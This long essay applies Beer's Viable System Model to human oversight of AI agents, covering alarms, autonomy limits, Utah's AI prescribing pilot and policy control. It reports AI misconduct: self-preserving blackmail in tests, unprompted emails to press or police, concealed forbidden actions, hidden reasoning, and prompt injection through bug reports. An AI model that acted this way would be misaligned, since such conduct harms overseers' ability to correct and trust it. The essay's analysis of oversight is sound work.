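Beer planned his boldest direct signal for the citizens of Chile. In a March 1972 paper, he argued that television had upset the balance between government and people. The government could now address every home daily, while the people still answered through parties and occasional elections, and he predicted that the resulting pressure would lead to unrest. He doubted that opinion polls or plebiscites would help, because whoever writes the question decides what people can comment on, and people who fear being identified may not answer truthfully.

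His alternative was the algedonic meter, a dial that its holder could set anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction without giving a reason. A properly chosen sample of people would watch television in official venues, with perhaps one meter between three of them. An electrical circuit would add up the settings and show the total on a meter in the studio, where the speakers and the viewers could see it. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, which reproduces an account by the writer Evgeny Morozov, instead describes dials in people's living rooms, connected through the existing television networks.

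The plan did not get far. Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built a prototype with ten meters in England, and it went to Chile for experiments. Beer also prepared a factory trial in which each section would set its own meter, and large meters at the entrances and in the boss's office would show the total. He cared more about making the reading common knowledge than about the wire that carried it. The boss would have seen the reading, the workers would know that, and the boss would know that they knew, so nobody could claim ignorance.

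The government fell before the trial could start. The only test used a lecturer and about fifteen people, all friends within the project. They quickly learned to rig the system, for instance by agreeing to alternate between approval and disapproval to confuse the lecturer.

The fifteen friends show how easily a group can game a signal that people can send without giving reasons, though they can't show how a nation would behave. The total also hides disagreement. If half the dials show complete satisfaction and half show complete disquiet, the studio meter reads the same as it would if everyone were indifferent. For the same reason, an online shop that adds up customers' ratings of its AI agents can miss a badly treated minority.

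Beer worried most about delay, since people may feel the effects of a policy long after its maker has been replaced. He quoted the British politician Richard Crossman, who complained on leaving office that he had taken the blame for his predecessor's foolish decisions and that his successor would get the credit for his own wise ones.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the software company installs a program that scores all 4,000 daily changes for danger and raises an alarm above a certain score. Four of the changes are harmful. The program catches 90% of harmful changes and misfires on 1% of the others:

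true alarms = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 a day

false alarms = 0.01 × 3,996 ≈ 40 a day

share that are real = 3.6 / 43.6 ≈ 8%

The program raises eleven false alarms for every real one, although it sounds accurate. This happens because only one change in 1,000 is harmful, and any of the other 999 could trigger a false alarm.

The company can move the threshold. If the scores of harmless and harmful changes follow two bell curves of equal width, the figures above determine the distance between the curves, and the other rows of the table can be calculated from that.

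| Misfire rate | Harmful changes caught | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 4.0 | 400 | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 2.8 | 4 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82% |

The right threshold depends on who receives the alarm. The ten people who can judge a change could check 44 alarms a day with about a fifth of their 200 readings. That would be a good use of those readings, because a flagged change is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. If the same alarms went to the head of security, they would arrive every 33 minutes, day and night, and the head of security would probably mute them within a week. The strictest threshold would suit that person better because it raises only about two alarms a day, most of them real, but it misses more than half of the harmful changes. The company can use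 both thresholds on the same score, sending every alarm to the readers and only the highest-scoring ones to the head of security as well.

The readers then decide what else goes up. If they confirm 90% of the real alarms and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones, they pass on about three real alarms and two false ones a day. That is a great improvement, but it makes the readers an intermediate layer that can suppress a warning. Beer's clock offers some protection, because an alarm that nobody answers within an hour could go up automatically. The auditor could also include dismissed alarms in the daily sample.

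A shared cause can also set off many alarms at once. If the supplier's new language model makes all 100 agents worse on the same morning, a hundred indices may leave their range together, and people could easily miss a separate emergency among them. Software can group alarms that seem related, but that takes some diagnosis, and Beer wanted an alarm that works without diagnosis. A workable compromise is to send the first alarm at once and add a running count of the others.

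The direct route therefore suits events that are hard to undo and that a simple rule can recognise with near certainty. One example is customers' passwords appearing in a public file, since the leak is hard to undo and a program can detect it by looking for exact matches. A vague suspicion that an agent is behaving oddly meets neither condition, so it should normally go to somebody who has time to look into it.

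### Legal duties, whistleblowers and reports from agents

Some laws now require AI developers to send an alarm outside the company, to a higher level of recursion in Beer's model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 suggests deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

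California's SB 53, also from 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

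These duties resemble timed escalation, except that Beer's alarm lapses if the unit recovers in time, whereas a developer must report an incident even after dealing with it. The legal version seems better for faults that other developers may share. But California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look carefully may have nothing to report. SB 53 also requires the state to accept reports from the public, which reduces this problem a little.

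Whistleblower protection is closer to the direct call. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, whether inside the company or to the authorities. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, which is a long wait for an urgent matter. They need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses, a sensible exception because that person has the most reason to bury it. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

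The software company rents its model, so it isn't covered by the duties on model developers and has to design its own channel. It could let the coding agents use that channel as well. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents could answer most questions about events that their reports had left out, so the agents often have the relevant information. An agent that has seen the duplicate-refund test fail twice could send a short note to a named person, with a link to the log. The note shouldn't pass through the AI reviewer or the orchestrating program, since either might leave it out of a summary.

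Without an agreed channel, an agent may choose a worse one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in tests its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing, when its instructions had encouraged it to act boldly. An email based on a misreading of the situation could do serious damage. With an internal channel, a mistake wastes only somebody's time, but the wasted time adds up. If agents raise a needless concern about 1% of their changes, people get 40 a day, as with the scoring program. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a bug report for every agent that reads it to raise the alarm, and then attack while people are busy with the false alarms.

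### An alarm that relies on the system it watches

All of Beer's indices begin with data from the unit they describe. He noted that production figures originate only at the plant, where production happens. At the software company, the payments agents maintain the code that records failed refunds. If one of them accidentally breaks that code, recorded failures drop to zero and the index wrongly shows an improvement.

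Beer wrote that when people deliberately conceal an organisation's danger points, these "tend to signal themselves", and that an experienced user of the model can find half a dozen causes of concern in a day or so. This describes a visitor who looks at the organisation directly, so it is better evidence for the audit channel than for the alarm. It is also subject to selection bias, because a consultant never hears about the problems that stayed hidden.

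The company can make its alarm less dependent on the agents. The recording code could send a signal every minute, with an alarm if the signal stops. This would catch a crash, but not a program that keeps running and sends wrong figures. Comparing the shop's refunds with the bank's own statement would catch many of those errors, because the agents can't edit the bank's records. The company could also occasionally plant a duplicate refund in a test account, without warning the payments team, and time how long it takes a person to hear about it.

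## How much freedom can AI units have before the whole loses cohesion?

Audits and alarms deal with what AI units have already done, but the software company also has to decide how much each unit may do without asking. Beer's rule was that the metasystem must intervene, but only as much as is needed to keep the system together. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes this rule from *The Heart of Enterprise*, along with Beer's bolder claim that freedom "is in principle a computable function of systemic purpose as perceived". Critics object that such freedom is only nominal.

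A small case shows what the computation could look like. Suppose each of the company's four teams can write prices in either pounds or pence. The teams can combine their choices in 2⁴ = 16 ways, but the shop works only if all four agree, which leaves two. The least intervention that will do is:

log₂(all combinations) − log₂(combinations that serve the purpose) = 4 − 1 = 3 bits

The teams lose four bits if the engineering manager orders everyone to use pence, because only one combination remains. They lose only three if the manager requires them to agree on a unit but lets them choose it. This is one reason to prefer coordination to command. Suppose each team also chooses between two testing tools, and all 16 combinations work. The rule then requires no intervention, and a manager who standardises the tools for tidiness needlessly removes four bits.

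How much freedom the units can have depends on the purpose of the whole. If the company planned to sell the four teams' software as separate products, some teams could use pounds and others pence. Somebody has to decide the purpose, because it can't be calculated. Somebody also has to know which combinations fail, and nobody had thought about mixing pounds and pence before the £40 coat sold for 40 pence. The rule is therefore more useful for finding needless restrictions than for proving that the remaining ones are enough.

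### The law of cohesion

Freedom at one level also depends on the levels next to it. Beer's law of cohesion for multiple recursions covers each pair of neighbouring levels, which he called x and y. If x is the company and y is the level of its teams, the law reads:

V(team operations that the company's System 3 can reach) = V(metasystem of team 1) + … + V(metasystem of team 4)

Here V is the variety each side can handle. A rough measure of it is the number of open questions each team's management settles in a week. If each of the four teams settles 30, the engineering manager must be able to handle 120. A manager who can follow only 40 leaves 80 decisions that nobody can coordinate across teams. One who handles 200 must be settling 80 questions that the leads have not taken up, such as the wording of individual changes.

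The same balance has to hold between a team and its agents, so a gap at one level affects the next. If the payments lead has stopped keeping track of the agents' decisions, the engineering manager can learn about them only through the audit channel. But the law doesn't determine how tight control should be, because the two sides can match at a high or low level of intervention.

### Means in exchange for results

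Beer expected the two levels to negotiate how much freedom a unit has. He called this the resource bargain: the unit agrees to do some of the many things it could do, and the level above provides the means. The unit then accounts for its results, not for each step. The payments lead might receive 25 agents and a fixed computing budget in return for repairing 60 bugs a day and keeping duplicate refunds to at most one in 10,000. The lead decides how to divide the work. If the engineering manager later forbids a useful tool, the lead can reopen the bargain, because 60 repairs may no longer be possible.

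The bargain also motivates people, because a lead who misses the target may lose part of next year's budget. A coding agent does not negotiate its budget or worry about its job, so the company should make the bargain with the lead. The spending cap still limits the agents.

A parent company can also give a subsidiary too much autonomy. Buyers routinely assure a company they are taking over that it will keep its autonomy. Beer called this "poppycock", though he thought buyers often believed it. The subsidiary becomes a System 1 unit of its new parent, and the links between the two managements inevitably take up some of its variety. Beer thought a parent that left all of that variety intact would very likely face a reverse takeover bid, in which the subsidiary tries to gain control of the parent. He predicted the same for a parent that gives too much variety to a subsidiary it already owns.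 He gave no cases or figures, so this is best read as a consultant's rule of thumb.

Something similar could happen with AI agents, even if they had no ambition to take control. Suppose the payments agents gradually take over writing the tests, choosing the tools, drafting the team's standards and preparing the figures from which the manager sets the budget, because each step saves time. After two years, nobody at the company can change how payments work without the agents, and the company has to plan around whatever they do well. The company could check for this dependence by running payments for a week on another supplier's model, or with half the agents switched off.

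### Autonomy without trust

Beer's case for local autonomy rests on the centre's lack of variety, not on trust in the agents. Even if people trust the agents very little, the agents must decide on the 95% of changes that people can't read, or the company must do without those changes. *Pathways to AGI* adds that autonomy must have a limit, because a wholly autonomous unit would no longer belong to the larger system.

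The centre's lack of variety does not justify making 4,000 changes a day. A steelworks can usually tolerate this lack because mistakes show up as scrap, complaints or a bad month, and the foreman learns from them. But if an agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, learning from the mistake won't restore them.

A simple calculation separates the two cases. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the damage if it is, r the share of the damage that the company can later undo, and c the cost of having a person check the action first. If the check would catch the error, it is worth making when:

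p · L · (1 − r) > c

Suppose it costs £10 for a person to check an agent's action. When the agent rewrites a help page, it makes a mistake 2% of the time, which does £500 of damage, and the company can undo 95% of that. The expected loss is 50 pence, so the agent should act alone. When it deletes old customer records, it makes a mistake only 0.1% of the time, but the damage is £200,000 and permanent. The expected loss is £200, so a person should check first, even though the agent makes mistakes a twentieth as often. If the company keeps deleted records for 30 days and can thereby undo 99% of the damage, the expected loss falls to £2 and the agent can delete records without a check.

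Companies can give their agents more freedom by making more actions reversible. But a change that is easy to undo at first may be very hard to undo a month later, when thousands of other changes depend on it. Nobody knows the probability of rare disasters, so it seems wiser to require permission for every action that could do great and permanent harm.

Beer's argument for giving units freedom applies to AI units when somebody can notice and repair their errors in time. When actions are irreversible, the centre's lack of variety is a reason to give the units less freedom. If there are too many such actions for people to check, the company should take fewer of them.

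### Should an AI unit be viable at all?

The model requires each System 1 unit to be viable itself, with its own identity and means of adapting, and this rule suits AI badly. Beer quoted with approval a warning from the journal *Brain and Strategy* that removing any of the five functions from a subsidiary, such as its freedom to invest its surpluses, may leave it unable to operate. Managers of a subsidiary should avoid this weakness, but somebody overseeing an AI agent may want it, because an agent that can't pay for its own computing or renew its own passwords stops when people stop supporting it.

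One answer is to treat only teams of people and AI as viable. The payments team is then the smallest viable unit, and its agents are equipment. People supply the identity and the outlook, and somebody is accountable for what the team does. But people must also supply whatever regulation the agents lack. If the 25 agents cannot coordinate with each other or notice that a bank has changed its rules, the lead, whose attention is already scarce, has to do it for them. Human control can also become nominal. If the lead has not read a change in months, the agents are running payments even though the organization chart still shows the lead in charge.

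The other answer is to accept viable agents within limits. *Pathways to AGI* leans this way, since it describes viable components nested inside viable wholes, from models and agents up to institutions and regulators. It also calls for a capable system to pursue long tasks while still accepting interruption and correction. Beer's definition allows this because a viable system can still depend on things outside itself. He pointed out that a person dies in a box without air and that an astronaut needs a space suit, yet we count both as viable. An agent could plan its work, correct its errors and adapt to new tools while depending on the company for computing power and for passwords that expire every night.

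An AI unit's ability to adapt conflicts with its dependence on an overseer. A viable system survives disturbances it has never met before, and it may treat a correction from its overseer as one more disturbance. For example, the better an agent is at working around a missing password, the less an expiry date on its access limits it.

The first answer seems the safer default while people can still regulate the team. But viability consists of several abilities, and a company can grant them separately. Letting an agent coordinate its sub-agents and recover from a failed test reduces the lead's work at little risk. Letting it acquire resources, copy itself or revise its own standing instructions adds much more to its independence than to its usefulness. An agent with only the first two abilities is not viable in Beer's strict sense, so the recursion ends at the team. The company shouldn't expect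 Beer's claims about viable units to hold below that level.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

Utah is testing how to widen an AI unit's freedom in steps. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The AI can only choose among preapproved topical treatments, and exclusion rules that the state calls "hard stops" require it to turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

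ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The Utah office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes to 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly, after the fact |
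| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions, and physicians review every reported harm or disagreement |

The bigger difference is that in the press account a stage ends after a set number of patients, while under the state's rules it ends only when physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases. If there is a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

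The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), works much like a resource bargain. Nolla gets twelve months of relief from state rules, solely for the service it proposed. In return, it must meet the benchmarks and file monthly reports, and the state can end the arrangement at any time. The office also writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases to people. But the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can't waive federal law, and that the pilot may raise questions about federal approval of medical devices.

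Formally, Utah treats only the human-AI team as viable, because every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name. In the later stages, that physician may never have seen the patient or the prescription. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said of an earlier Utah pilot that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

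### What evidence should earn more freedom?

Saving physicians' time is the reason to leave the first stage, but it doesn't show that leaving is safe. A high agreement rate is evidence of safety if it covers enough cases. If physicians would really agree with the AI only 92% of the time, and each patient had one prescription, the AI would still have an 18% chance of scoring 95% or better over the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance over 500. Nolla's own figure from earlier cases is an agreement rate above 96%, which is only slightly over the 95% threshold.

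Hard stops need to be counted separately. If only ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered one and the AI caught all ten, it might still miss up to 26% of such cases (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Getting that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 cases without a miss. Testers could supply these cases by posing as pregnant or underage patients, and the state has outside organisations stress-test the system's guardrails. Rare harm is harder to rule out, because if one patient in 1,000 has a severe reaction, there is still a 61% chance that none of 500 patients will.

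Agreement also doesn't prove the AI is right, because a physician who sees its choice first may simply accept it. In some cases, physicians should write their own prescription before seeing the AI's. This would also show how often two physicians agree. If they agree only 90% of the time, physicians who agree with the AI 97% of the time are probably deferring to it.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, suggests two refinements. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic grades each disagreement with a physician by its risk to the patient. The pilot was originally to leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 for each group of medicines. This is sensible, since 250 correct renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence about another. By the same reasoning,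 a unit should go back a stage when it gets a new version of its underlying model.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned of only after the launch. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, for instance of side effects and new drug interactions. Better statistics would not answer this objection. If the board is right, a physician who reviews only the AI's record can agree with the AI every time and still miss what an examination would have found. The state has since begun consulting a working group of the board on new proposals. The office is also less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo, so success with acne creams would not justify the same steps for heart medicines, for example.

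### What scales of autonomy measure

The software company could copy Utah and give each agent a level. Researchers have published several scales, but they measure different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's course the model controls, from a model with no influence to one that writes and runs new code on its own. It argues that the risks to people grow as the model controls more.

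Thomas offers a useful way to compare them. He borrows the philosopher A. J. Ayer's idea that freedom is room to move, and that it depends on how many obstacles the room contains, how large it is and who sets its boundaries. These three can vary independently. Feng and colleagues mainly measure the obstacles, since an approver can block an action while an observer mostly watches. Mitchell and colleagues come closer to measuring the size of the room. Utah's 2026 stages remove obstacles one by one, but the room stays small and the state still sets its boundaries.

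The scales can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders. In its last stage, Nolla's AI is near the top of the first scale because physicians only look at a sample afterwards, but near the bottom of the second because it picks from a fixed list. A payments agent that writes and runs its own code but needs a person's approval for every merge is lower than Nolla's AI on the first scale and at the top of the second.

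Neither scale ranks actions by how easily people can undo them, although that mattered most in the comparison of help pages and customer records. The company would do better to set permissions for each kind of action than to give each agent a single level. The same payments agent could then rewrite help pages freely, change the refund code subject to review within a day, and delete customer records only with a person's approval.

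## Can people still set policy when operations and planning are automated?

Somebody has to decide that an agent may rewrite help pages freely but needs a person's approval to delete customer records. In the Viable System Model this is the work of System 5, and at the software company a small policy group of people does it. How many such questions reach the group depends on what System 3, which runs present operations, and System 4, which plans for the future, settle between themselves. Beer described this dependence in two further axioms of management. The second axiom equates the variety that System 3 has at its disposal, as a result of the first axiom, with that of System 4. The third gives System 5 whatever their balance leaves over:

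V(System 3) = V(System 4)

V(System 5) = V(what Systems 3 and 4 leave unsettled)

The match in the second axiom lets Systems 3 and 4 settle most proposals by adjusting dates and budgets. For example, System 4 might propose moving all the agents to a new language model, while System 3 can identify which payments jobs the move would interrupt. If System 4 makes three proposals a month and System 3 makes hundreds of operating decisions, those decisions will mostly determine the company's future. If System 4 makes 200 proposals and System 3 can test only 20, the company either ignores the rest or adopts them untested. Even when the two are evenly matched, a few proposals go to System 5 because their goals conflict, for instance when preparing for a new kind of shop would mean closing a profitable one.

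### What reaches the people at the top

Like the first axiom, these have no agreed unit, but counting questions gives a rough idea of how they work. Suppose that people run both systems at the software company, and that they fail to agree on ten of the 50 questions that arise between the systems each month. The policy group then decides those ten. Now suppose that AI agents take over both systems, deal with 2,000 questions a month and fail to agree on one in 1,000. The group then decides two questions a month.

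The third axiom still holds, since the group can easily handle two questions. But suppose 20 of the 2,000 concern what the company is for, such as whether agents may use shoppers' past purchases to charge them different prices. If the agents disagree about these no more often than about anything else, the group will see one such question about every four years. The agents' agreement is also weak evidence that the answer was right, especially if both systems run on the same language model.

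The axiom determines how much System 5 must be able to absorb but not which subjects it should decide. This omission may matter less in a firm run by people, because a planner and an operations director with different careers behind them will probably argue about anything important. With automated systems, the company should send the group all questions on certain subjects, even when the agents agree, as well as any questions they disagree on. Somebody should also read a random sample of the questions the agents settled alone, in case they misclassified some.

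The group also depends on System 4 for information. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer called System 4 "the biggest switch" because it passes on both internal information from System 3 and news from outside. If agents run System 4, they select nearly everything the group knows about the company and its market. The group may then approve sensible proposals for years without being able to tell whether they were the right ones to consider.

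### Holding the title and holding the function

Beer regarded a decision as the end of a process that starts with a great many possible outcomes and removes them until one is left. On this account, whoever removes most of the outcomes does most to set the policy.

Suppose next year's plan depends on four questions: who supplies the language model, which goods to sell, how to set prices, and what agents may do with customers' data. Each question has four possible answers, so there are 256 possible plans, or eight bits of choice. The planning agents choose the supplier first, as a technical matter, and the supplier's terms rule out half the answers to each of the other questions.

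| Step | Who takes it | Plans left | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Planning agents | 8 | 5 |
| Shortlist | Planning agents | 2 | 2 |
| Final choice | Policy group | 1 | 1 |

The group is formally in charge throughout and makes the final choice, but it contributes only one of the decision's eight bits. Beer used a map to explain the effect of the early step. If someone looking for a town settles its latitude first, they also rule out every longitude where that line crosses the sea. A preliminary conclusion that seems unimportant can therefore remove most of the options in other parts of the decision.

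A count of bits doesn't measure how much each choice matters, so the final choice between two plans may still be the most important, for example if they differ on whether the company stays a shop. The group may also have shaped the shortlist without seeing it, perhaps by ruling in advance that every plan must allow a change of supplier within a month. To find out who sets policy, the company could trace who narrowed the options in a few of last year's big decisions, and whose criteria they used.

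### The collapsed metasystem and its reverse

Beer used the decerebrate cat, an animal without its higher brain, to represent an organisation whose System 4 is weak and whose System 5 has gone back to handling operating problems. He wrote that the members of System 5 may still be seen around the building, but only as the System 3 managers they used to be. The organisation then lacks the foresight that System 4 would supply and the will and judgment that System 5 would supply.

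Automation could also lead to the same condition in another way. If the planning agents produce excellent forecasts that are too long and technical for the policy group to follow, the group will probably turn to matters it understands, such as last week's outage or the coat that sold for 40 pence. The people at the top would then respond only to incidents, even though System 4 is strong.

Beer wrote much less about the reverse case, in which System 4 dominates. He quoted a warning from *Brain and Strategy* that without constant exchange between the three systems, System 3 develops tunnel vision and System 4 is prone to "flights of imagination". In *Brain of the Firm* he added that System 4 supplies System 5's picture of the world, and that the organisation is hallucinating if this picture does not largely match the world outside.

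At the software company, an AI-run System 4 might forecast every month that rivals are about to overtake the company, and recommend another reorganisation before anyone knows whether the last one worked. The policy group would agree each time because the forecast seems to leave no choice and the group has no other forecast to compare it with. Such a company would look energetic and far-sighted. One check is to record the forecasts and score them against what happens. If the agents gave 50 events an 80% chance each, about 40 should have happened, and 25 would be far too few to explain by bad luck. But the company can't score a five-year forecast in time to act on it.

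People will be tempted to defer to such a system because it may well do much of the work better than they can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results. However, people had chosen the ten faults, and existing benchmarks determined what counted as success. There is no such benchmark for whether a shop should charge each customer a different price, so good results on measurable tasks are a poor reason to leave that question to the agents.

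### Who is System 5?

So far System 5 has been a group of people in a room, but Beer came to doubt that it was so easy to identify. In Chile he had taken President Salvador Allende to be the System 5 of the state, but in 1972 Allende told him that System 5 was the people. Beer remarked that perhaps a president embodies the people, or perhaps a gang of thugs takes over the presidency, as he thought had happened in 1973. Somebody still held the title after the coup, which shows that a person can be president without performing the function Allende had in mind.

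An AI developer could also answer that it serves the people, but the public does not elect its executives the way Chileans elected Allende, and can constrain them mainly through the law. Beer wrote that the worst confusion of his career concerned the purpose of a health system, because there were as many answers as interests involved. The purpose of an AI model could easily cause the same confusion. Anthropic, for instance, has founders, employees, customers and, since its shares began trading in November 2026, a much wider group of shareholders, and its models also affect people who are none of these.

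Allende's answer gives the software company a reason to ask who could overrule the policy group. If shoppers object to individual prices and have no way to make the group reconsider, the group is setting policy that applies to them without representing them.

### Can a written identity keep AI systems to a policy?

People can also set policy for AI systems in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the text in training, calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and says all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. In Beer's terms, a System 5 at the company's level is writing an identity for units several levels below, and a single text can shape every copy of a model. That would make the text a very strong amplifier of human policy if training worked as intended,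 but Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such training changes behaviour in older Claude models that sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

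Another set of experiments compared several kinds of example conversation. The table gives the average rate of harmful choices across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing somebody for a crime.

| What the model trained on | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Refusals in situations much like the tests | 15% |
| Refusals in such situations, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
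| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The advice needed 1/28 as much text as the method in the row above it. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19%. They concluded that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action.

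The results on other tests matter more to somebody setting policy. Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A company that trained its model this way would be reassured by the scores and less likely to notice the remaining misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did better in the audits too. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. That gap is a problem for a text meant to give the model an identity, and it persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

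Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who worked at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes departures from the text harder to spot.

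The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over to unfamiliar situations, but mostly in small and medium-sized models and on a limited set of tests. They did not claim to have ruled out harmful behaviour elsewhere. A written identity is best treated as a statement of what people want, and they still have to check the models' behaviour against it in situations unlike the training. Because no text can cover every question, the policy function stays with whoever can amend the text and find out whether the models follow it.

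### Delaying a training run

A policy decision is easiest to recognise when it goes against the momentum of operations. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model in November 2026. At the end of that month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed this until January. No incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time.

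Anthropic delayed training despite considerable pressure to continue. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

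The company changed the standard that a training run had to meet before it could start. Nothing had broken, so the change was neither a repair by System 3 nor a response to an alarm. If automated systems had been running operations and planning, with instructions to start the run in November at the lowest cost, they might have produced an excellent schedule without evaluating whether the run should start, because that was already decided in their instructions.

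Outsiders can't easily tell how much the decision changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Moving 100 people is harder to fake than moving a date, but the public can't check that either. Evaluators inside the company perhaps could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The delay is therefore good evidence that people at Anthropic can still change the pace of development, but it doesn't show that they could change its direction.

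### When a human decision can change the outcome

The software company's policy group needs some information that the planning agents do not select. The auditor could report directly to the group, as an urgent alarm already does, and the group could get a second forecast from another supplier's model. Its members could spend a day a month with customers and the people who answer complaints. These sources will be less complete than the agents' reports, but they can show the group when those reports have left something out.

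The group also needs time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If all 20 policy questions a month reach the group and it meets for four hours, it has 12 minutes for each. Beer wrote that a corporate plan must continuously abort, because the world keeps changing. Automated planners may revise a plan every hour, so the version the group approves in the morning may be out of date by lunch. The group would do better to set limits that apply to every version.

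Another option is to slow the agents down. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait gives people time to examine the model, but it only helps if they do so and can still decide not to use the model in that research.

People can reject a plan only if they have a real alternative. Beer wanted managers to test alternatives themselves in a control centre inspired by the war rooms of the Second World War, where paper would be banned. One wall would show the current state of the company, another its past, and a third the best available forecasts. The fourth would hold a working model of the business with knobs, so that managers could change an investment and see the projected effects over ten years. The aim was to learn which assumptions mattered most and which policies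 were most vulnerable to likely events, rather than to make exact predictions. AI agents could now build such a model cheaply for the policy group, but the group would have to be free to change its assumptions and to have somebody else check how it works. The alternatives must also be feasible. For example, the group can't change supplier if no other supplier's AI model can run the payments code.

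Finally, the group needs the power to stop the agents by means that don't depend on them, such as cancelling their passwords or cutting off the computing budget. It also has to be able to bear the consequences of using that power. For AI developers, much of the damage comes from rivals who carry on, which is an argument for the legal speed limits that Amodei proposes for the whole industry. The software company would lose orders, so a simple backup system that can take orders for a day without any agents would make the group much more willing to switch them off.

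## What evidence is there that the model helps, in organisations or in AI systems?

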